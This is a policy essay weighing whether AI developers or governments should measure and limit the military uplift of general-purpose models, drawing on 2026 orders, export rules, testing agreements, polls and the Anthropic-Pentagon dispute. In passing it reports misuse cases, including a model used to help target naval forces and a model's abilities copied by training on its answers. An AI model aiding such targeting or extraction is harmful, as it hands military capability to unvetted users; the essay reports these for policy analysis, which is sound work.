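# Whether developers or states should judge the military capability uplift of AI models

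## What military uplift is and who could judge it

Military uplift is the military capability a user gains from an AI model, compared with what they could do without it. Armed forces now use the same general-purpose models that companies sell to the public, such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Although developers did not build these models for war, they can summarise intelligence, write software, draft plans and answer engineering questions.

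Militaries used AI long before that. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from a study group at Harvard's Belfer Center, mentions a logistics planner that the US military developed in the late 1980s, and Project Maven, which has applied image recognition to surveillance data since 2017. In both cases a ministry ordered a system for a known job and could check whether it did that job. But a company builds a general-purpose model before its military value is known, and that value becomes clear only when somebody tests the model or uses it in war. Someone then has to decide how much military capability the model adds, whether that is too much, and what to do about it. One view is that the state should make these judgments through its defence and export authorities. The other is that companies must assess and restrict their own models without waiting for the state.

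### A comparison between two performances

Defence ministries already define capability with some care. SEBoK's *Capability (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, reproduces the US Defense Department's wording of 2009, "the ability to achieve a desired effect under specified (performance) standards and conditions", and a British version of 2004, under which the user defines the capability. Uplift inherits both features. It needs a stated user and a stated task:

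*uplift = what the user achieves at the task with the model − what the same user achieves with the best alternative*

The achievement must be something one can score. For military work, *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes measures such as decision time and targeting accuracy.

Others define uplift differently, which makes published results hard to compare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several definitions. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's testing institute focuses on harmful real-world tasks and bad actors, Anthropic has a similar focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI has used the word for the difference between one version of a model and the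 next. Although the word suggests improvement, uplift can also be zero or negative. In a laboratory trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an AI system gave volunteers false details about the equipment, which confused them badly.

Most of the difficulty is in the second term, the baseline, which is what the user could achieve with the best tools and knowledge available without the model. Researchers usually estimate it with a control group that has internet access but no AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that even this is hard to arrange because search engines now show everyone AI answers. Anthropic has dealt with the problem by limiting its control group to online resources from 2023. Comparison with such a group measures what AI adds to a world without AI, but anyone deciding about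 a single new model needs to know what that model adds for somebody who could switch to a competitor's model or download a free one.

### Whose capability, and at what

Suppose a model is good at turning satellite images into lists of vehicles. A large military already has trained analysts and specialised software for this, so its gain may be mostly speed and volume. A rival great power is in a similar position, but outsiders have to guess how well it already does the task without the model. It may also have its own models. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations, according to the Belfer Center. Smaller states often cannot afford to train an advanced model, so licensing one may give them a capability they would otherwise lack. An armed group with a freely downloadable model might improve the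 most at the task itself, yet gain little military capability if it has no weapons to strike the vehicles.

The gain also varies with the user's skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that novices can get and understand information relevant to biological and chemical weapons faster with general-purpose AI than with internet searches alone. A specialist who already knows the material has less to gain from that kind of help. In cybersecurity, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets up separate scenarios for attackers of different skill, from simple phishing to state espionage, and estimates the risk without AI before adding AI's contribution. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a related framework in which AI can raise the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, the chance of success at each step,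 or the size of the harm. A model that doesn't improve experts' abilities could therefore still add greatly to the risk by increasing the number of people able to attempt an attack.

These differences also determine whether a result showing uplift is good or bad. A defence ministry pays for uplift to its own forces, while an export authority tries to deny the same uplift to a rival.

A general-purpose model has no single uplift figure because it has many users and many tasks. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts military AI into decision support, weapon control, support of operations and administration, and shows that a criticism of one kind of system often fails to carry over to another. The same is true of gains, and minutes saved in planning cannot be added to percentage points of target accuracy.

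For some tasks, the best alternative is something other than a language model. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) notes that Ukraine's military deploys large numbers of models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest hardware. Compared with these, a large commercial model might not improve a drone's aim but might help a good deal with the staff work behind the mission. Uplift also changes when a model is adapted. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes how commercial laboratories fine-tune their models on military data for military customers. Testing the public version therefore gives little information about the adapted one.

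### Measuring, setting a limit, acting

Judging a model's military uplift involves three tasks, which people often conflate when they argue over who should judge. The first is to measure the uplift, the second is to decide how much is too much, and the third is to act on the result by releasing the model, withholding it, limiting its customers or requiring a licence. Different people can do each task. Measuring uplift well requires access to the model and a baseline; setting the limit well requires some authority to weigh security against other goods; and acting well on the result requires legal or technical control of the model.

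A US executive order of June 2026 draws an unusually clear distinction between measuring a model's capabilities, setting a threshold and acting on the result. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department, determines the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Action remains voluntary. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the section may not be read as a mandatory licensing scheme.

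Practice may be departing from the order's text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered, and called it a de facto licensing system. The order also deals only with cyber capabilities, so it leaves out conventional military capability, meaning targeting, planning, drones, missiles and anything else outside cyber and weapons of mass destruction.

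Measuring uplift does not settle the other two decisions. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out an early method for estimating the added risk from openly released models, but says the method alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh that risk against the benefits. The paper on the laboratory trial with the confused volunteers advises against treating uplift as a yes-or-no finding. That is reasonable advice for a scientist, but an official who must grant or refuse a licence needs a threshold.

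A limit set without measuring capability can also be easier to abandon. US rules long used training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, as a stand-in for danger. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended its controls on that basis. Within four months, under a new administration, it announced that it would rescind them, citing burdens on industry and harm to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie argue that the limit was so easily abandoned because no one had specified what harm it was meant to prevent. The change of government also explains part of the reversal, but neither side had a measurement of capability to cite.

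### Capability and use

Judging a capability means finding out what a model enables someone to do, while a use restriction forbids certain uses whatever the model's measured capability. The Defense Department makes this distinction in its glossary, where it adds that a capability "may or may not be accompanied by an intention". So do Gupta and Reddie, whose definition of AI weaponization covers both intentional employment and "objective immediate capability".

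Google's agreement to supply AI for classified Pentagon work is an example of the second kind of rule. According to press reports summarised in an analysis from Fudan University, the contract allows "any lawful government purpose", but also says that the systems should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. These terms apply however capable the model is, so nobody has to measure uplift to write them.

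The two disputes that dominated 2026 in the United States both involved Anthropic, but one was about uses and the other about capabilities. The Pentagon quarrelled with the company over permitted uses, while the government's order to suspend access to one of its models concerned advanced cyber capabilities. A company may have a strong claim to decide one of these matters but not the other. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a parallel debate in civilian policy over whether to regulate models or their uses, and proposes regulating the large developers themselves instead.

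### The candidate judges

**The developer** chooses the training data, runs the earliest tests, decides who gets access and can watch for misuse on its own servers. Most leading developers have a developer framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. Companies write these policies themselves and can revise them. A developer's control over a model is limited once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make the model work, because it cannot recall them.

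**The defence ministry** knows what its own forces can do and has intelligence about others. Much of this information is classified, meaning that the law keeps it secret because disclosure would damage national security. To see it, a person needs a work-related reason and a security clearance, which is an official finding, after a background investigation, that they can be trusted with secrets up to a certain level. Most employees of AI developers have no clearance. Measuring against a classified baseline, which includes this secret information, can show that an apparently large gain is small, or the reverse.

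The ministry routinely exerts its influence through purchasing. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes military procurement as a chain that runs from identifying capability gaps to testing and accepting what suppliers deliver, and argues that states can use it to carry out their legal and policy commitments. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, orders standard test methods for AI in national security and an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Its stated aims are reliability, robustness and control, which matter to a buyer but don't establish how much the same model would add to an adversary's forces.

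**The export authority** controls who abroad may receive an item. In the United States, the State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, technical data and services on the US Munitions List. Exporting these generally requires a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Whether an export under the EAR needs a licence depends on the item, destination, recipient and purpose. Exporters normally decide which regulations cover their product, but officials can correct them. Export law can stop a transfer to a rival, but it was not designed to measure how much a model adds to military capability.

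**Civil testing institutes**, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), employ specialists who test advanced models. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to a government announcement in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that these agreements allow testing both before and after release, and that earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms. Access depends on the companies' consent. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise warns of gaps in coverage under the June order because a major developer can decline to take part.

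**The legislature** can assign any of the three decisions to any of the others, and can make voluntary steps compulsory. It seldom measures anything itself. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules that combine both kinds of judgment (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft would require the Pentagon's testing office to check that autonomous and AI systems work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, and would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The testing office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. A bipartisan Senate bill that followed in October would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

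### The two positions

The argument for having states judge uplift is that they have the knowledge and authority to do so. Only a government can compare what a model can do with the secret capabilities of its own forces and its adversaries, and only a government answers to voters for the use of force. NSPM-11 bases trust in the military on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" from the democratic process to the people who carry out the mission. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which those people depend, or prevent its use. On this view, a company that decides how much military power is too much is making a public decision without being elected to make it.

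Those who want developers to judge argue that the company knows what it has built before any official does, and that only the company can hold the model back at that point. Release may be irreversible, while state review is voluntary, covers few capabilities and can take months to arrange. The state is also a customer, with an interest in getting the most capable model quickly. In their view, a developer that sees a serious danger and waits for instructions is choosing to let others bear the risk.

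## The argument that states should judge

Those who think states should judge argue that defence is a public function for which elected governments are accountable. They add that only a government can weigh a new capability against its alliances, rivals and war plans, so a company that grants or withholds military capability is making foreign policy without a mandate. Most people who defended these claims in 2026 were arguing about use restrictions, which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had put in the news, so their reasoning applies only partly to military uplift.

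### A public function

In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, compares a model to a fighter aircraft. He argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly. He concludes that decisions about government power belong to democratic processes, and that a company should not settle them through its product's design. He also thinks Anthropic was free to refuse the sale, and that the Pentagon should have looked for another supplier instead of threatening the company.

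Officials have made a stronger claim. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Defense Department insists it should be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (Change Research, 2026) summarises the view of Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as being that AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. Under such a duty, a company could not walk away, which Rozenshtein would allow.

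Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of the premise. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) quotes him as saying that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but he holds that a company may keep some general limits on use. So neither side wants developers to approve individual operations.

The aircraft comparison supports state control of exports better than state control of testing. Lockheed's engineers know more about the F-35 than most officials do, but Lockheed still needs the government's permission to sell it abroad. Generals also know more about war than ministers do, but take orders from them. Neither example is a reason to take testing away from the engineers. The aircraft comparison also fits general-purpose models poorly. Lockheed has no civilian customers for the F-35, whereas a ruling on a model's military uplift could also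 affect the hospitals and schools that use it. Those who want states to judge can answer that export law already covers goods with both civil and military uses.

### Rivals, allies and mandates

If a test shows that a model halves the time an army needs to plan a strike, whether that is too much depends on which rivals can already plan that fast, which allies need the help, and where the government expects to fight. Ministries have secret information and the authority to trade these concerns against each other. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave a partial example of this weighing at a Senate hearing in 2026. According to Fudan University, he told senators that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", and cited greater capability, a changing threat and lessons from operations in Iran. A developer can read news reports about the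 Iran operations but has no operational records of them.

A ministry with the authority to judge may still use it carelessly. Toh and Ayoub, who write for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, report that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons systems and to assess the risk of civilian harm. They also doubt whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check systems that suppliers treat as proprietary, and they describe industry leaders taking a larger part in policy on the testing and oversight of their own products. An official finding might then rest largely on a company's evidence. Supporters of state judgment can reply that a weak testing office is a reason to strengthen it, because giving the decision to the company, which has a commercial interest, would leave no one able to overrule the company.

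The claim about foreign policy is most persuasive when one imagines a company with different politics. Rozenshtein describes a future president whose AI supplier, Elon Musk's xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks that president should be free to drop the supplier. Anyone who approves of Anthropic's refusals has to allow xAI the same freedom, and may like the results less. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), adds the strategic concern that American companies may refuse defence work or attach conditions to it, while Chinese law requires companies to support the state's objectives.

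Yet a single refusal often changes little. By May 2026, according to Fudan University, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use". A company's refusal can shape foreign policy only if the company is well ahead of its competitors or would take a long time to replace. Granting capability can matter more than refusing it. A developer that publishes a model's weights offers the model to every army in the world, also without voters' approval. A government that objects to refusals but ignores releases is protecting its own supply, which is a much weaker justification than democratic principle. The US government has at least restricted access as well as opposing refusals, since it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to a model.

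### Who answers for a secret judgment

Suppose an official decides in a classified memo that the uplift a model gives a rival is tolerable. Voters cannot punish that decision if they never hear about it, even though the official in principle answers to them through the defence secretary and the president. Toh and Ayoub find that the Pentagon often hides even basic facts from Congress and the public, such as which types of AI it is adopting and whether they work. The military keeps its AI inventories secret, although its unclassified spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023.

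The legislature is supposed to fill this gap through budgets, hearings and laws, but it has had trouble keeping up. At the hearing where Michael spoke, Senator Joni Ernst said that policy was lagging behind the technology. The administration had asked to raise the budget of one Pentagon group working on autonomous systems from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. Fudan University also notes that some members of Congress struggle to get full technical details of what runs on classified networks. The executive does not always consult the legislature on much larger matters either. When The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled Americans in March about the strikes on Iran, 56% thought the president should have sought authorisation from Congress first, and 28% did not.

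Courts can check whether officials stayed within their powers, a narrower question than whether they judged well. For example, Anthropic went to court to challenge the Pentagon's move to label it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had doubted beforehand that the move would be legal, because the relevant statutes deal with hostile acts such as sabotage and subversion. The government had issued only one order under one of those statutes, against a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. A judge can decide whether such a law covers an American company's licence terms, but without a standard from Congress, the judge has no basis for deciding how much targeting capability is too much.

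The best reply from those who favor state judgment is that secrecy delays accountability but does not prevent it. Legislators on the right committees can read classified files, and a new administration inherits its predecessor's records and can reverse its decisions. A company's internal decision may be just as secret, and elections give no one access to its files. This reply is fair as long as the records exist. Fudan University lists what investigators would need after a strike that killed civilians: the basis for choosing the target, any influence a model had on the target's priority, the quality of human review, and preserved logs. A later review of an uplift judgment would need equivalent records: the test results, the baseline, the threshold, and the name of the official who applied it.

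### What "lawful" leaves open

Government lawyers often settle the limits on a model's use with an all-lawful-uses clause, a contract term that lets a military customer use the model for anything the law permits. The argument for the clause is that elected legislators made the law, so a company that adds further limits is substituting its preferences for theirs.

But some of the old limits on state power were practical and not written into law. Rostoum gives the example of a linguist at the National Security Agency who understands all 22 dialects of Arabic. Such a person would be so rare that the agency would have to save them for its most important targets. An AI system that handles every dialect at once removes this constraint. Extra surveillance then costs almost nothing, and the agency can do far more of it under the same law. Rozenshtein makes the same point about surveillance statutes,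 which lawmakers wrote long before a machine could monitor millions of people simultaneously. On this reasoning, large uplift is itself a reason to ask whether existing law is still adequate.

Vague rules cause a related problem. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Fudan University reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regards "appropriate" as a flexible concept. Flexibility makes military sense, because a missile defence system and a drone over a city need different kinds of supervision, but it also lets a commander comply with the rule while exercising very little judgment.

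Officials reply that existing law and policy already rule out the alarming uses. According to an NBC News report republished by WCBM, the Pentagon says it regards mass surveillance of Americans as illegal, and its policy requires a human to be responsible for lethal force. Officials add that elected representatives should close any gaps in the law, because rules set by vendors would vary from one chief executive to the next. This answers the claim that companies should write the missing law, but it is less reassuring about the period before Congress acts, because the department can rewrite its own policy.

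Legality is even less useful for judging uplift to other countries. The law of war governs how a force may attack, but it sets no limit on how much a model may speed up a rival's military planning.

### Which state should judge

A model trained in California may have users in dozens of countries. The developer's home government has the legal power to block the model but answers only to its own voters. The other countries' governments may care just as much about the outcome, but they usually cannot inspect or withdraw the model.

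The principle that states should judge would also let the Chinese government decide how much Chinese models should help its military. Arguments from sovereignty support that conclusion, but arguments from democratic accountability do not, because the Chinese government faces no competitive elections. The democratic argument therefore applies only to democracies, and even there it leaves out foreigners affected by the government's decisions.

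Defenders of the state can answer that a company represents foreigners no better than a state does. Allied governments can at least bargain with Washington through existing channels. The US State Department has also promoted a political declaration on military AI that calls for testing, oversight and compliance with international law. Such a declaration may bring national standards closer, but it does not settle whose test counts when two governments disagree about the same model. In practice, the developer's home state will usually decide, because it can enforce its decision.

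### The case for Congress

Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set the rules, rather than the Pentagon or the companies. He objects to terms negotiated between a defence secretary and a chief executive because they last only as long as both stay in their jobs. A company's limits also don't bind a government that can buy from another supplier. Legislation stays in force when the supplier or the president changes. He suggests that Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, what companies must or must not build into systems they sell to the government, and what the military and the companies must report.

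This position would deny the executive its discretion to do whatever existing law permits, and it would make a company's private limits less important. It has a mixed group of supporters. Daniel Castro, a vice president at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with some corporate funding, argued for it in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026). Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) describes a joint letter from an AI safety nonprofit, the watchdog Common Cause and a libertarian student group, which asked Congress to examine the dispute. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, said in Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) that the dispute was happening because Congress had set no clear limits on AI in lethal weapons.

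Slotkin then introduced a bill that would turn two existing Pentagon guidelines into law, barring AI from deciding on its own to kill a target and from helping the military conduct mass surveillance of Americans. It would also ban using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that in June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. Four months later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits in that bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

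Slotkin's bill shows how easily the executive can regain discretion. The defence secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances". One critic in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* calls the bill's undefined standard of "appropriate" human judgment a loophole that could make the law meaningless. Another observer thinks the exceptions are strict but concedes that the Pentagon tends to find ways around Congress.

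LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that Congress cannot foresee all the choices in government AI deployment that affect safety and constitutional rights, let alone write rules for each. This is a serious problem for a statute that fixes a numerical threshold for uplift, because new models could make the threshold obsolete within months. It is less serious if Congress names the body that must test models, states what that body must weigh, and requires regular reports. The Slotkin and Kelly proposals regulate how American forces use AI. They neither set an uplift threshold nor establish such a testing process, and they leave open how much capability a company may supply to anyone else.

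### Whom the public wants to set limits

The state's case depends on democratic consent, so voters' views matter. Four American polls in February and March 2026 asked who should prevail when a company and the military disagree. ITIF commissioned Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026). The Economist/YouGov asked about the subject in a March poll that also covered Iran. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Change Research's survey of voters followed within days.

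| Poll | Date and sample | Choice | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult for ITIF | 25 February; 1,976 adults; ±2 points | Companies may restrict uses, including surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must give the military full access | May restrict 53%; full access 29% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 6–9 March; 1,563 adult citizens; ±3.4 points | Companies should be able to restrict military use, or the military should be able to use AI tools "any way it wants" | Companies 44%; military 25%; not sure 32% |
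| ARI | 6–8 March; 2,200 adults; ±2 points | What the government should do if a company refuses use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons | Negotiate limits or safeguards 41%; require the company to allow the uses 12%; ban it from doing business in the US 16%; not sure 31% |
| Change Research | 8–12 March; 1,541 registered voters; ±2.6 points | What should happen if a company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes | Company decides 42%; compromise 23%; military may use it regardless 17% |

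In all four polls, few people wanted to give the military unrestricted access, and support was lowest where the pollsters offered a compromise. The wording explains some of the difference. The Pentagon was asking for any lawful use, which is narrower than "any way it wants", and ARI's question named the two most alarming applications. Morning Consult also found that 67% thought companies had a responsibility to set limits even if the government disagreed, but people could agree with that without giving up military access.

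None of the four questions offered Congress as an answer. Some people who chose "something else" in the Change Research poll asked for congressional rules anyway.

Party loyalty had a strong effect. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026) reports that Democrats favoured the companies by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%. When Change Research asked about Anthropic and Hegseth by name, 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 4% with Hegseth, while 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth and 14% with Anthropic. Some respondents were probably judging the administration more than the principle, and a dispute between a Democratic president and a conservative company might produce a very different pattern. Many also knew little about the subject. In Morning Consult's February poll, 56% had heard not much or nothing at all about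 the dispute.

Americans also do not particularly trust the companies they would allow to set limits. When Morning Consult asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 22% of respondents chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% the military and 14% AI companies. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% of registered voters said the administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress. People may still want an institution to hold a power they think it is using badly. Gallup found that 54% wanted the government to write rules for companies that develop AI, and about as many wanted companies to write shared rules together, so support for government rules is compatible with a role for industry.

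Other surveys cover the uses of military AI and offer little evidence on who should decide. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, found 51% against and 36% in favour of the military using AI to select targets. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. In every country, support was lowest for fully autonomous lethal force, but respondents did not reject military AI in general. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinion changed when the question supposed that another country was building them.

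Even if 53% of adults would let a company restrict its product, that would not give the company a mandate, because it holds no public office and voters cannot remove its directors. But the polls do weaken any claim that a company defies the public will when it refuses a military use. They do not show what people would think after hearing classified evidence, or whether foreigners would accept an American decision. The closest evidence on judging capability itself comes from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, which found that 78% favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems. That would give officials the final say over a company's product, but the question did not mention military uplift.

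## The argument that developers should judge and restrict without waiting

The case for letting developers judge military uplift has four premises: developers usually know about a model and its capabilities before officials do, they know how their models fail, they can act before release, and they share responsibility for harm they could have foreseen. The first premise matters because officials can audit an AI system only after learning that it exists and what it might do. On this view, a company should assess its model, and restrict it if necessary, without waiting for state approval, which may come late, or never come if no official list names the capability.

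### Who sees a capability first

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests the company designed itself. Some involved locating people from fragments of information, and others involved weapons engineering, such as building a drone that can strike a moving target. On some tasks, models did what only a few highly trained experts could do before. The US executive order of June 2026 covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not have prompted these tests.

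Developers can also watch what people do with models on their servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts to develop conventional weapons. The company shared intelligence with the authorities where it thought this appropriate. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that one operation was linked to Iran and used Claude to help target US naval forces. A defence ministry might discover such an operation through its own intelligence work, but the company holds the record of the users' prompts and the model's answers.

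However, Anthropic found this misuse in models that were already on sale, so a developer can find misuse before the state does and still be too late to prevent a release. Only one of the cases that Anthropic published involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and in that case someone copied a model's abilities by training on its answers. A developer is also likely to find only the capabilities it looks for, and it cannot monitor a model that others run on their own computers. Because Anthropic published only the most notable cases, outsiders cannot tell how common military misuse is or how much of it the company misses.

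### How models fail

Dario Amodei's reasons for refusing one military use rest on knowledge of this kind. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writes that today's leading systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". (The administration uses the name Department of War for the Defense Department.)

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains why such failures are hard to predict. A targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Its performance may also decline after deployment, and its operators may be unable to see why it chose a target. The paper adds that militaries around the world have said they lack the AI expertise to keep their doctrine and rules up to date.

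Developers know more than most officers about these general weaknesses, but an army knows more about the desert. Finding out whether a particular system will fail on a particular mission takes both kinds of knowledge, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues want researchers involved alongside officials at every stage of regulation. This premise is also of limited use for judging uplift. A rival gains little from an unreliable model and most from one that works well, and knowing how a model fails does not help anyone decide how much military capability is too much.

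### Acting before the state does

Before release, a developer can withhold a model, delay it, limit which customers can use it or train it to refuse certain requests. After release, the developer keeps some control as long as the model runs on the developer's own servers. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), for instance, the company may block outputs as the model produces them, or slow or end a customer's access.

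State review is slower and has gaps. The American process is voluntary, and the European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. A company that waits for approval of a model that speeds up targeting may therefore be waiting for a decision no one is obliged to make. Official silence could mean that officials have looked at the risk and accepted it, or that no one has looked. If no one has, a company that releases the model has already made the judgment by itself.

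Anthropic has at times gone further than official lists. Amodei writes that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The Defense Department had designated some of them as Chinese military companies, which implies that it had not designated the rest. Anthropic based this restriction on who the customers were, so it did not have to measure what the model added to their capabilities.

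Acting early is most defensible when the restriction is easy to undo. If a company withholds a model's weights and the government approves publication two months later, the release is only two months late, whereas published weights cannot be recalled if the government objects. But delay also does harm, because hospitals, businesses and allied air defences must do without the model in the meantime. A company that restricts a model because it suspects a danger should therefore tell the authorities promptly, so that the restriction does not become permanent by default.

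### Responsibility for foreseeable harm

The UN *Guiding Principles* on business and human rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the most developed official statement of what companies owe to people harmed by their products. They are not a treaty and create no new legal liability. They say that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights whether or not states meet their own obligations, and even where national law does not require it. They also say that companies should respect the standards of international humanitarian law in armed conflict.

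The principles count a government customer as a business relationship, and they cover omissions as well as actions. A developer therefore still has responsibilities when its customer is a ministry and the sale is legal. It should investigate likely harms as early as possible, including during contract negotiations. If it contributes to an abuse, it should stop doing so. If it is connected to a customer's abuse only through its product, it should use whatever influence it has to stop the abuse, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. When it cannot deal with every danger at once, it should begin with those that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible. The publication of dangerous weights could meet both criteria.

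Developers have more at stake if they can be complicit in what others do with their models. According to the commentary on the principles, the test for complicity in international criminal law is generally whether someone knowingly gave practical help that had a substantial effect on a crime. Moral complicity is broader. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that people can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, and that blame depends partly on how much they knew and how much their contribution mattered.

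Military contracts make it harder for developers to claim to be distant suppliers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve military advantage or decision-making, for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". A company that adapts a model for a targeting cell contributes more to the result than a company whose public chatbot an officer happens to use, and it can foresee more of that result.

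Still, most military work involves no abuse. The law of war permits attacks on military targets, and helping an army carry out lawful attacks faster is not complicity in a crime. The UN principles give a developer grounds to refuse help with unlawful killing or repression, but no way to decide how much lawful military power is too much, or whether a model should be allowed to shift the balance between two armies.

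Engineering ethics adds a professional duty. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, tells engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If a client insists on plans that fall short of engineering standards, the engineers must withdraw. Few people who train AI models are licensed engineers, so the code applies to most of them only by analogy. It supports warning and withdrawing, but does not authorise engineers to take over the client's decision.

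### May restrict, must restrict, may override

The claim that developers should judge can mean three different things. The most modest is that a developer **may** restrict its model. This hardly depends on the four premises, since companies in a market economy can normally decline business for good or bad reasons. Special knowledge makes a refusal wiser, but a company is free to refuse without it. The law can remove that freedom. According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to force the removal of Anthropic's safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence. Refusal can also be expensive. The Pentagon barred Anthropic from military contracts, and an appeals court upheld the ban in September (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

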